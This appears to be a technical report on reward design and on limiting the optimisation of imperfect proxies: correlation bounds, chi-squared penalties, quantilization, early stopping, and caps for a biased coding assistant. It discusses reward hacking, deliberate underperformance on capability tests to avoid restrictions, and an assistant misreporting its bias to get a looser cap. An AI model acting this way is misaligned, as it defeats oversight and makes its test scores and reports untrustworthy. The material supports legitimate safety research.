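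The company should then look for cases where the remaining objectives recommend different actions. It can start by asking about single environments that have several, but not all, of the features. Pairwise comparisons become more useful once the company roughly knows what is best and needs to rank the other options. Some questions should cover situations that have not come up yet, and some comparisons should be between kinds of work that customers usually judge separately.

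Information gain helps to choose between questions, but it doesn't show whether an answer is worth having. In the lava example, when the robot has only Alice's original proxy, it goes round the lava and gets 8 units. A reliable answer about lava would let it gain 2 more units by crossing if crossing is safe. The chance of that is 53%, so the answer is worth 0.53 × 2 ≈ 1.06 units. After Alice has also written a reward for the map with lava, the chance that crossing is safe falls to 12%, and the answer is worth only about 0.24 units. If a question takes effort from her equivalent to half a unit, it is worth asking in the first case but not in the second.

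A low probability of danger is not enough reason to stop asking questions. If B has a probability of 1%, a robot that maximises expected value plans to cross. In that 1% of cases, a reliable answer would replace a loss of 90 with a gain of 8. The answer is therefore worth 0.98 units, almost as much as when B was as likely as A.

These calculations depend on the list of candidate objectives and the model of how people choose, so the company should set aside some answers and check whether it can predict them. These should include answers about unfamiliar cases and answers from people who did not supply the other evidence. If the predictions are poor, the company should revise the list or the model before asking more questions, because more answers would only make it more confident in the wrong objective. If the predictions are good and no remaining question is worth asking, it can stop.

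## Optimising a reward known to be imperfect

When no further question is worth asking, the company may still have several objectives that fit the evidence but would lead to different behaviour. It can choose a rule for weighing them against each other, or train on a single proxy and limit how far the assistant may move from its ordinary behaviour.

### Choosing between objectives that disagree

Suppose objective A has a probability of 0.9 and objective B has a probability of 0.1, and a company can train any of three policies. The best available score is 10 under A and 0 under B. Policy 2, for example, scores 4 under A and −1 under B, so its regret, or shortfall from the best score, is 6 under A and 1 under B.

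| | Score under A | Score under B | Expected score | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy 1** | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 | 20 |
| **Policy 2** | 4 | −1 | 3.5 | −1 | 6 |
| **Policy 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Maximising expected value gives policy 1, and the worst-case rule gives policy 3. Minimax regret, which makes the largest regret as small as possible, gives policy 2.

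Maximising expected value gives the best average result if the probabilities are right, which suits a company that makes many similar choices and can absorb the losses. The company can also check whether an error in the probabilities would change its choice. Policy 1 has the highest expected score when A's probability is above 0.76, and policy 2 has it when that probability is between 0.2 and 0.76. An estimate of 0.9 that might really be 0.8 is therefore good enough, because policy 1 scores highest at both values.

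The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, so it suits irreversible harms whose likelihood nobody can estimate. It would pick policy 3 even if B had a probability of one in a million. The baseline can also change its choice, as with the robot's two routes, but does not affect the choices of the other two rules.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities either, and it counts missed gains as well as losses. Its weakness is that adding an option it rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the company could also train a policy that scores −50 under A and 15 under B. The best score under B is now 15, so the largest regrets of policies 1, 2 and 3 become 35, 16 and 15. The rule switches from policy 2 to policy 3, even though it rejects the new policy, whose largest regret is 60.

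The decision-theory paper *Quantile Maximization* places the worst-case rule at one end of a family of rules that compare policies by a quantile of their scores, such as the score that a policy reaches at least 95% of the time. The worst-case rule uses the lowest quantile. Higher quantiles are less cautious, but a small increase can change which policy is chosen. In the example, the choice switches from policy 3 to policy 1 when the quantile rises above 10%, because the rule then ignores B completely.

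All these rules can fail badly if the true objective is not on the list. Limiting how far the policy can change offers some protection without requiring a list.

### Correlation under a base policy

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective in ordinary behaviour. For example, a traffic planner might reward self-driving cars for raising the average speed, because higher speeds usually mean shorter journeys. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define this relationship by how strongly the proxy and the true reward correlate across the states and actions that a base policy visits, such as a model of ordinary human driving.

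In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, cars trained only to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but left the cars on the ramps stuck. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the correlation between average speed and true reward in ordinary traffic did not reveal this problem. They call it reward hacking when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

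To calculate the correlation, subtract each reward's average under the base policy and divide by its standard deviation there. Write Z for the true reward after this step and P for the proxy. The correlation is the average of their product under the base policy:

r = E_base[Z × P].

The size of a policy change is measured by its chi-squared divergence. If μ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, then

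χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base.

This is zero if the two policies behave identically, and large if the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does.

Now write G for the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, and H for its gain in true reward. Both are averages per step, in units of the base policy's standard deviation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

H ≥ [G − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r,

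provided that r is positive and the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does. The proof has four steps:

1. Let D = P − rZ, which is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for. Under the base policy, D has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
2. Under the new policy, the average of D is G − rH. Since the base average is zero, this equals the sum of (μ_new − μ_base) × D over all states and actions.
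3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products. Here it shows that the sum is at most √(E_base[D²]) × √χ², which is √((1 − r²) χ²).
4. Therefore G − rH ≤ √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

At a correlation of 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6, so the penalty is 0.6 for a divergence of 1 and 1.2 for a divergence of 4. If the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation with a divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With a divergence of 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may fall.

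The bound can detect memorised answers even when the average error is small. Suppose the coding assistant's ordinary policy makes a good repair on 50% of steps, fails on 49.9% and returns memorised answers on 0.1%. A good repair earns 0.9 under both rewards, a failure earns 0 under both, and memorised answers earn 1 under the proxy and 0 under the true reward. The correlation between the two rewards is then about 0.998.

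A policy that always makes good repairs has a divergence of 1, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.93 standard deviations. The actual gain is 1. A policy that always returns memorised answers has a higher proxy score, but its divergence is 999. The bound allows a loss of about 1 standard deviation, and the actual loss is almost exactly that.

Because G cannot exceed √χ², the guaranteed gain is at most 0.5 × √χ² at a correlation of 0.8 and about 0.15 × √χ² at a correlation of 0.3. The largest possible guarantee is therefore smaller for weakly correlated proxies, even though the bound divides by r. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. A designer who relied on the bound in such an environment would keep the base policy and miss the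 improvement.

### Testing the penalty in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a policy to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ², a method they call occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO). Developers of language models already use a similar penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of how many times as common a behaviour becomes, whereas the chi-squared penalty grows with that number itself. If a behaviour becomes 1,000 times as common, the logarithm is only about 7.

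The usual KL penalty also compares the policies' actions in each state, not how often they reach each state. Small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes patients, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step ended with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply.

Besides traffic and glucose, the experiments covered lockdown policy in a simulated pandemic, a language model, and a robot that waters tomatoes. The glucose proxy prioritised the cost of insulin, and the pandemic proxy left out political costs. The language model's proxy was a small reward model, and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The robot's proxy rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appeared to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), using the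 best penalty strength for each method.

| | Proxy, no penalty | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traffic (thousands)** | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| **Pandemic** | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| **Glucose (thousands)** | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| **Language model** | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
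| **Tomatoes** | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the policy did worse than the base policy in every environment. The chi-squared penalty prevented this everywhere and beat the usual KL penalty, but not all of the improvement came from chi-squared. A KL penalty on states and actions together scored −48.9 on the glucose task, close to the −47.6 for chi-squared, so most of that gain came from counting how often the policy reached each state. On the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states alone did best, at −10.24. The language model results differ by only 0.13, less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

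The table also makes every method look better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty strength using the true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well would have less need for a proxy.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies the worst-case rule to every reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy. There are infinitely many such rewards, but a formula gives the worst one for any policy.

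After standardising, each of these rewards can be written as rP + √(1 − r²)W, where W is a signal uncorrelated with the proxy. A change of policy has a total size of √χ². A part of size G is in the direction of the proxy, so by Pythagoras' theorem the rest has a size of √(χ² − G²). In the worst case, W penalises all of the rest. The guaranteed gain is therefore

rG − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

At r = 0.8 and G = 1, this is 0.8 for a divergence of 1 and −0.24 for a divergence of 4, compared with 0.5 and −0.25 from the earlier bound. Both formulas are positive exactly when G exceeds √((1 − r²) χ²), so they identify the same policies as certain to beat the base policy, though they can differ on which of those policies is best.

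Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise the new formula and compared them with ORPO in the same five kinds of environment. The worst-case figures below use a scale on which the base policy scores zero, and they exclude situations the base policy never reaches.

| | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min | True reward: base policy | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
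| **Traffic** | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| **Pandemic** | −5.31 million | −63 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| **Glucose (true reward in thousands)** | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| **Language model** | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
| **Tomatoes** | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

The max-min method had a better worst case in all five environments, by a very large margin in the traffic and pandemic ones, but it earned more true reward in only two. This might be expected of a worst-case method, since it gives up some true reward to guard against other possible objectives.

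Part of the improvement may come from estimating the divergence more accurately. Both methods estimate it by training a separate network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and Liu and colleagues trained this network for longer than in the original ORPO. When they gave ORPO the same extra training, its worst case improved from −27.5 to −8.8 on the glucose task. It reached −1.09 on the tomato task, beating max-min, but stayed far behind max-min on the traffic and pandemic tasks.

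Every trained max-min policy scored below zero on the max-min objective, whereas the base policy would score zero. The training therefore did not find the policy that the theory recommends, and none of the trained policies has a worst-case guarantee of beating the base policy.

A designer who knows more about the true reward can get better results. In another version, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with unknown weights that are not negative, which rules out many implausible rewards. Under this assumption, the worst case was a gain of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. The worst-case weights also show where a policy is vulnerable. In traffic, they fell mostly on the distance between cars, which a designer could examine more closely. However, when the true reward included a feature that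 the proxy had left out, both gains became losses, of 0.12 and 0.17 respectively.

Both methods need a value for r, which nobody knows in advance. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The choice made a large difference in the tomato task, where max-min earned a true reward of 8.24 with r at 0.4, but 0.13 at 0.1 and 0.37 at 0.9. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result at 0.1 to excessive caution, but errors in the training are a more likely cause, because the most cautious policy is the base policy itself, which earned 5.96. They suggest starting with a moderate value, or estimating r by collecting true judgements on a sample of behaviour.

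### Stopping before the proxy leads the wrong way

A designer can also limit optimisation by stopping it early. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often the true reward rises and then falls as optimisation of a proxy gets stronger. They collected 30,400 data points from small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random ones. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. The effect was milder for agents that discount the future heavily.

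Their explanation represents each policy by its expected visits, as in the proof about hackability. The policies fill a solid with flat sides, and each reward points in a direction. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, the true reward almost always rises at first. When the policy reaches a side of the solid, it has to slide along that side, which may lower the true reward.

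Suppose the coding assistant has 10 hours to divide between correctness and readability, and starts with none allocated. The proxy gives 2 for each hour of correctness and 1 for each hour of readability, but their true values are 1 and 2. The proxy rises fastest if the assistant adds two hours of correctness for each hour of readability. When time runs out, it has spent about 6.7 hours on correctness and 3.3 on readability, and the true value has risen to 13.3. From there, it can raise the proxy only by moving hours from readability to correctness. Moving all the readability hours raises the proxy from 16.7 to 20 but lowers the true value to 10.

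A designer who knows the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and true rewards can stop training before the true reward falls. If training moves in a direction at an angle α to the proxy, that direction is at most α + θ away from the true reward's direction, so the true reward cannot fall while α + θ is at most 90°. In the example, θ is about 37°, so training should stop once α exceeds 53°. Moving hours from readability to correctness is at an angle of about 72° to the proxy, so the assistant stops before this move, at a true value of 13.3.

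This partly answers Neth's objection that a designer cannot know when to stop optimising without measuring true utility. The designer needs only the proxy, the shape of the solid and a limit on θ. But the designer must still get that limit from evidence about the true objective, and the exact shape is too complicated to calculate in a large environment.

Stopping early loses reward when the proxy is better than feared. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, stopping would have given up 3.3 of a possible 20. In their tests, Karwowski and colleagues found that early stopping prevented the fall every time, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average.

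### Sampling from ordinary behaviour

Quantilization limits optimisation by choosing at random from a base policy's better actions. Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI designed to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible behaviours by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q as measured by the base policy's probabilities, and samples from those. Each behaviour it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, and all others get a probability of zero. If harm is never negative, expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base policy. This bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

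With q = 0.01, the multiplier is at most 100, so an expected harm of 0.001 per task can rise to at most 0.1. The memorised answers make up 0.1% of the assistant's ordinary behaviour and get the highest proxy scores, so they all fall within the top 1%. The quantilizer therefore returns them on 10% of tasks, which reaches the limit, whereas an assistant that maximised the proxy would always return them. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer would return them on 1% of tasks.

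The multiplier applies to each sample the quantilizer draws. If the assistant samples a complete repair from the top 1%, the expected harm from the repair rises by a factor of at most 100. If it instead makes three decisions during the repair and samples each from the top 1%, some sequences of decisions become a million (100³) times as likely.

The correlation bound shows how strongly one can select on a proxy and still be guaranteed a true gain. Suppose the proxy scores of ordinary repairs are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 with true value. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q has a chi-squared divergence of 1/q − 1. Sampling from the top half gives a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.80, which guarantees a true gain of about 0.25. Sampling from the top fifth gives a divergence of 4 and a proxy gain of 1.40, but the guaranteed true gain is still about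 0.25. At the top tenth, the bound no longer guarantees any gain. Sampling from the top 1% may still work well, but a correlation of 0.8 doesn't guarantee it.

### When an error in the reward helps

Differences between the proxy and the true reward can cause losses, but some can help an AI learn what the designer wants. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows this for policy gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. These methods gradually raise the probability of outputs that earn more than the current average reward.

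In the simplest version of their model, each output has a score that determines its probability. The score changes at a rate of

probability of the output × (its reward − current average reward).

Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. The policy initially gives the best output a probability of 1%, the mediocre one 20%, and the others 79% in total, so the average reward is −0.62. The best output's score rises at 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016, while the mediocre one's rises at 0.20 × 1.42 ≈ 0.28, about 18 times as fast. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre output. The average reward then approaches 0.8, the best output becomes even rarer, and learning almost stops.

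Now suppose the proxy gives the mediocre output −1. The average reward falls to −0.98, so the mediocre output's score starts to fall while the best output's still rises. This proxy is hackable, but the policy that maximises it is the intended one. Shang and colleagues prove that this false reward can save any amount of training time if the best output is rare enough at the start.

They also identify reward errors that do little harm. A wrong reward below the model's average at the start of training usually has little effect, unless it goes to the best output. A wrong reward for a very unlikely output also matters little, but the starting probability low enough to guarantee this shrinks exponentially with training time. A company therefore can't assume that rare memorised answers will stay harmless during a long training run.

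These proofs assume a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exactly calculated training steps. The result also depends on how similar the outputs are, because learning a mediocre output can help the model find a better, similar one.

An experiment with a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, tested the idea. Each response had to meet two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half credit for each constraint, and the other gave credit only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, half credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could lead it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. There were exceptions, including cases where the model learned both constraints quickly with half credit but the stricter reward failed.

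The coding company could use this result when deciding whether to reward programs that pass only some of their tests. Rewarding only programs that pass every test may work better if the assistant often passes the easy tests and occasionally passes them all, but if it never passes them all, that reward gives it nothing to learn from.

Beneficial errors also make a proxy harder to judge from its accuracy alone. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and checked how well a reward model's accuracy at ranking outputs predicted how much the language model improved. Ignoring errors unlikely to do harm usually improved the predictions, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

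### What the base policy has to provide

Laidlaw's bound, the max-min method and quantilization all give guarantees relative to a base policy, so the guarantees are weak if that policy is bad. If the coding assistant's ordinary work falls 3 standard deviations short of the best possible and the correlation bound guarantees a gain of 0.5, the assistant may still fall short by 2.5. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives no useful protection if the base policy already causes serious harm on one task in fifty, because the bound allows 100 times that rate, which exceeds a probability of 1. Early stopping does not need a base policy for its angle test, but the quality of the result still depends on where training starts.

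The base policy must also include the behaviour the designer hopes to find. If the assistant never uses a repair technique, a quantilizer cannot select it and the correlation bound does not cover it. If the assistant uses the technique very rarely, making it common produces a large divergence and therefore incurs a large penalty, whether the technique is a good solution or a new way to cheat.

This caution can greatly reduce how much the policy improves. In traffic and glucose control, training with the chi-squared penalty improved on the base policy about 85% as much as training on the true reward did. In the pandemic simulation, it improved only 11% as much.

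Even with a good base policy, the company has to estimate the correlation from a sample, which can easily miss rare failures. In the earlier example, 500 steps of the assistant's ordinary work have a 61% chance of containing no memorised answers. The two rewards then agree perfectly in the sample, so the company estimates r as 1 and sets the penalty to zero. Training can then make memorised answers arbitrarily common. The rule against behaviour outside the base policy does not prevent this, because the base policy occasionally produces memorised answers.

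The company can protect itself by assuming a lower correlation than it measured. If it assumes 0.95, the guaranteed gain from always making good repairs falls from 0.93 to 0.72, but the penalty for always returning memorised answers far outweighs their higher proxy score. The company should also have experts look for outputs with unusually high proxy scores, since training will make these more common.

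Training in stages can recover some of the lost performance by letting the assistant move further from where it started while people keep checking the proxy. The company trains the assistant until it has diverged modestly from the base policy, asks experts to judge a new sample of its work, and measures the correlation again. If the work has improved, the new policy becomes the base policy for the next stage. The checks have to remove harmful behaviour, because otherwise two rounds of quantilization at q = 0.01 can multiply the original harm by 10,000.

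## Setting rewards and limits for an AI whose own preferences are uncertain

Staying close to a base policy protects the company from errors in its proxy, but it also preserves the base policy's tendencies. If the coding assistant rewrites more code than a fault requires, it will probably keep doing so. If the company knows the size of this bias, it can offset it exactly with a penalty on the amount of code changed. More often, the company knows only a range of possible biases and needs a reward or limit that works reasonably well across that range.

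### Whether an AI weighs rewards against its own preferences

Bergemann and colleagues add the designer's reward to the AI's own payoff, which treats reward as a payment, like a bonus that a worker considers before deciding what to do. The AI researcher Alex Turner rejects this view in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward works by changing the AI. When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever led it to notice the rubbish and pick it up. The trained robot may keep tidying without seeking reward. It may ignore a button that delivers reward directly, because training never strengthened pressing it. Turner therefore advises designers to consider which habits each reward will build, rather than look for a reward that would be safe to maximise.

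His argument is about policy gradient methods, and part of it assumed that systems start training with no information about reward. In a note added in 2025, he accepts that this assumption is wrong for language models. They have already been trained on text about reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about how to get it.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, also separates the reward function from the motivations it produces, but in his view the reward remains one of the designer's main choices, even if the AI never pursues it. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he focuses on reinforcement learning agents as a possible path to human-level AI, and he wants researchers to work out which reward functions would produce agents that are not ruthless.

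Bergemann and colleagues can reply that preferences in their model need only describe stable, coherent choices, so the AI does not have to want reward. They cite Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT's choices in allocation problems often passed standard consistency tests, and Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models made more transitive choices. They also expect competition to favour coherent systems, because others could exploit an incoherent one through a series of trades.

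This reply justifies describing a finished assistant by a payoff function, but it doesn't show that a reward given in training will just be added to that function. Suppose the company trains its assistant with only a penalty of 0.4 per unit of code changed. The payment model predicts that each repair will shrink by 0.2 and then stop shrinking, because the assistant's own preference offsets the penalty. But in training, a smaller repair always gets a higher reward. Because training overwrites that preference, repairs can keep shrinking until the assistant changes nothing or the company stops the training.

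A KL penalty for departing from the base policy partly restores the balance between the reward and the assistant's own preferences. If the KL penalty has strength β, the best policy multiplies the base policy's probability of each action by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is equivalent to treating β × log(base probability) as the assistant's own payoff and adding the reward to it. If repair sizes in a given situation are normally distributed under the base policy with variance s², the size penalty of 0.4 per unit lowers the average repair by 0.4s²/β, which matches the reduction of 0.2 in the payment model when β = 2s². The same size penalty has a larger effect in situations where the base policy's behaviour varies more, so a penalty that corrects one kind of repair may overcorrect another.

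The payment model is therefore most reliable for a trained assistant that responds to the rewards it is offered, and is only a rough guide to the effects of training. This dispute matters less for limits enforced by software, which block an action whatever led the AI to attempt it.

### One cap for two possible biases

Suppose the company believes its assistant's bias b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. As before, the required amount of code θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the assistant's favourite repair is θ + b, and the loss is (a − θ)². An assistant free to choose any repair has an average loss of (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05, compared with 0.083 for making every repair the same size.

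The company could instead block every repair above a cap c. The assistant then chooses θ + b or c, whichever is smaller. A lower cap prevents more overshooting but also prevents the assistant from fixing faults that need a large repair.

To find the best cap, consider raising c slightly. This changes only the repairs that the cap restricts, which are those with θ between c − b and 1. For each of them, the squared error changes at a rate of 2(c − θ), so the average loss changes at a rate of

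∫ 2(c − θ) dθ from c − b to 1 = b² − (1 − c)².

At the best cap, this rate averages zero across the two biases. The company therefore sets (1 − c)² equal to the average squared bias, 0.05, which gives c = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.776. The average loss is 0.0332, about a third less than with an uncapped assistant.

If the company knew the assistant's bias, it would set the cap at 0.9 for a bias of 0.1 and at 0.7 for a bias of 0.3. It can't get these caps by asking the assistant for its bias, because an assistant with a bias of 0.3 prefers the looser cap and would claim a bias of 0.1. The assistant would answer truthfully only if the cap were at least as loose for the larger bias, which is the opposite of what the company wants.

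Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single cap is optimal here, even compared with menus of more complicated permissions, such as a set of allowed repairs with gaps in it. They start with any menu that produces truthful answers and replace each set of permissions with a cap that the assistant finds equally good, which never increases the company's loss. To keep answers truthful, the caps must not fall as bias rises, and moving every assistant to a suitable common cap then doesn't increase the loss either. The result holds when no possible bias exceeds the common cap, as here. It covers only schemes that permit or forbid actions without randomising, and it does not rule out doing better with rewards.

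### Cancelling the average bias

Bergemann and colleagues use a linear reward to cancel a bias that another AI has observed. The same idea works when the company knows only the average bias, although the loss is no longer zero. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are this report's own.

Suppose the company charges the assistant a penalty of 2m per unit of code changed. The assistant maximises

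−(a − θ − b)² − 2ma.

Setting the slope to zero gives a = θ + b − m, so the error is b − m. If m is the average bias, 0.2, the penalty is 0.4 per unit. An assistant with a bias of 0.1 then undershoots by 0.1, and one with a bias of 0.3 overshoots by 0.1. The loss is 0.01 in both cases, less than a third of the loss from the best cap. This remaining loss equals the variance of the bias, because the penalty cancels only the average.

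The company may also misjudge the average. If its estimate is wrong by e, the average loss becomes

average of (b − m)² = variance + e².

The cross term disappears because deviations from the true average sum to zero, so an error adds only its square to the loss. An error of 0.05 adds 0.0025. An error of 0.15 brings the loss to 0.0325, nearly as high as with the best cap, and an error of 0.2 brings it to 0.05, the same as leaving the assistant free.

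An assistant that favours an unusually large repair is more likely to have the larger bias, so the company can also pull all repairs slightly towards the middle. It does this by adding a second penalty, k(a − 1/2)². Write b̄ for the average bias and σ² for its variance. With both penalties, the assistant chooses

a = 1/2 + [(θ − 1/2) + (b − b̄)]/(1 + k).

Its error is therefore

a − θ = [(b − b̄) − k(θ − 1/2)]/(1 + k).

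The bias and the state are independent, and the state has a variance of 1/12, so the average loss is

(σ² + k²/12)/(1 + k)².

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives k = 12σ², and the loss becomes σ²/(1 + 12σ²). Here k = 0.12 and the loss is 0.0089. Statisticians call this kind of adjustment shrinkage. It sacrifices some responsiveness to the task to reduce sensitivity to the unknown bias.

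Shrinkage makes little difference here because the bias varies much less than the task does. If the standard deviation of the bias were 0.3, cancelling the average bias would leave a loss of 0.09, which is worse than making every repair the same size. Adding the second penalty would reduce that loss to about 0.043.

The company can get a similar improvement from limits. If it keeps the penalty of 0.4 per unit and blocks repairs below 0.1 or above 0.9, the loss is 0.0087. The table compares the options.

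| | Loss if bias is 0.1 | Loss if bias is 0.3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same repair every time** | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| **No reward or limit** | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.0500 |
| **Best single cap** | 0.0108 | 0.0556 | 0.0332 |
| **Best cap for each bias, if known** | 0.0087 | 0.0540 | 0.0313 |
| **Penalty cancelling the average bias** | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| **Cancelling penalty with shrinkage** | 0.0089 | 0.0089 | 0.0089 |
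| **Cancelling penalty with limits** | 0.0087 | 0.0087 | 0.0087 |

A more elaborate reward on the repair alone could not do much better. Under any such reward, the assistant's choice depends on θ and b only through its favourite action, θ + b. That action lies between 0.3 and 1.1 in 80% of cases, and within this range both biases are equally plausible. The two possible values of θ are 0.2 apart, so the best compromise is the midpoint, which has a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. The average loss therefore cannot fall below 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008.

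Asking the assistant to choose its own penalty does not produce perfect behaviour either. The company wants an assistant with a bias of 0.1 to accept a penalty of 0.2 per unit, and one with a bias of 0.3 to accept 0.6. The more biased assistant needs a bonus of at least 0.24 to accept the heavier penalty, but any bonus above 0.16 would lead the less biased assistant to choose it too. The loop test for truthful reporting therefore fails here too.

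### When a penalty is harder to set than a cap

These calculations assume that the company knows how strongly the assistant holds its preference. Suppose the assistant's payoff is −s(a − θ − b)², where s measures that strength. The penalty of 0.4 per unit then lowers each repair by 0.2/s. If s is 1/2, each repair shrinks by 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.05, which is no better than leaving the assistant free. A cap works equally well for any positive s.

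The assistant may also fail to find its best action. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) considers agents that may take any action whose payoff is within δ of the best, perhaps because they misread the contract or cannot compute the best response. With the cancelling penalty, the assistant's payoff falls by the square of the distance from its best action, so even δ = 0.01 allows it to miss by up to 0.1 in either direction. In the worst case, this miss adds to the existing error of 0.1, and the loss quadruples from 0.01 to 0.04.

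The company should therefore test a penalty at several strengths before relying on it. If repairs shrink by much more or less than the model predicts, either the model's value for s is wrong or training has changed the preference. Keeping limits in place during these tests restricts how large the mistake can be.

### When evaluating the AI first helps

AI companies often test a model's abilities before deciding how much freedom to give it. Bergemann and colleagues study whether this helps when the model can deliberately underperform but cannot pass a test beyond its ability. In their setup, an AI with capability c can take any action up to c. The designer knows how bias varies with capability and caps the AI's actions based on its test score.

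If bias falls as capability rises, testing the AI works as well as knowing its capability and bias exactly. Suppose one possible assistant has a capability of 1 and a bias of 0.1, and the other has a capability of 0.8 and a bias of 0.3. The company wants to cap the first at 0.9 and the second at 0.7. The more capable assistant gains nothing by underperforming, because it would get a tighter cap. The less capable assistant would prefer the looser cap but cannot pass the test. Testing reduces the loss from 0.0332 under the common cap to 0.0313.

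With the biases swapped, the more capable assistant has a bias of 0.3. The company wants to give it the tighter cap, but it can deliberately underperform on the test and receive the looser one. To remove this incentive, the company has to give an assistant that scores high at least as much freedom as one that scores low. The best rule that does this is the common cap of 0.776, so testing adds nothing.

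Bias may also rise and then fall with capability. In that case, the best rule gives a range of intermediate models the same cap and loosens it only for models that demonstrate very high ability. To find which models should share a cap, Bergemann and colleagues fit the squared bias with a curve that never rises with capability. The cap is then 1 minus the square root of the fitted value.

These results make it risky to give a model less freedom simply because it scores well on a capability test. The published policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI require stronger safeguards for more capable models, which is sensible if the scores are accurate. But Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of knowledge. Methods that reveal hidden abilities, such as adding a little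 noise to a model, could make it harder for models to underperform deliberately.

The negative result also depends on using caps alone. If the more capable assistant has the larger bias, the company can combine the heavier penalty of 0.6 per unit with a bonus for a high score. A bonus slightly above 0.24 is enough for that assistant to reveal its ability, and the less capable assistant cannot claim it. The company can then cancel both biases, and the only remaining loss comes from large repairs that the less capable assistant cannot do. Unlike a cap, a bonus works only if the assistant responds to bonuses, so a company that doubts this should not expect one to produce an honest test result.

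### Whether to reduce the bias or understand it better

The company might be able to train an assistant with a smaller average bias, or one whose bias it can predict more accurately. If it leaves the assistant free, the loss is b̄² + σ², so reducing the variance by 0.01 is worth exactly 0.01 whatever the average bias is. The best cap also depends only on b̄² + σ², but Bergemann and colleagues show that the resulting loss depends on the two terms in a more complicated way. For biases spread symmetrically around their average, it is

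b̄² + σ² − (2/3)(b̄² + σ²)^(3/2) − (2/3)(b̄³ + 3b̄σ²).

They prove that under this formula, reducing either the average bias or the variance makes reducing the other more valuable. Removing a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.0039 (from 0.0332 to 0.0293) when the average bias is 0.2, and by about 0.0067 (from 0.0154 to 0.0087) when it is 0.1. The company gives the better-aligned assistant a looser cap, so the assistant's behaviour depends more on its own preferences, and predicting those preferences matters more.

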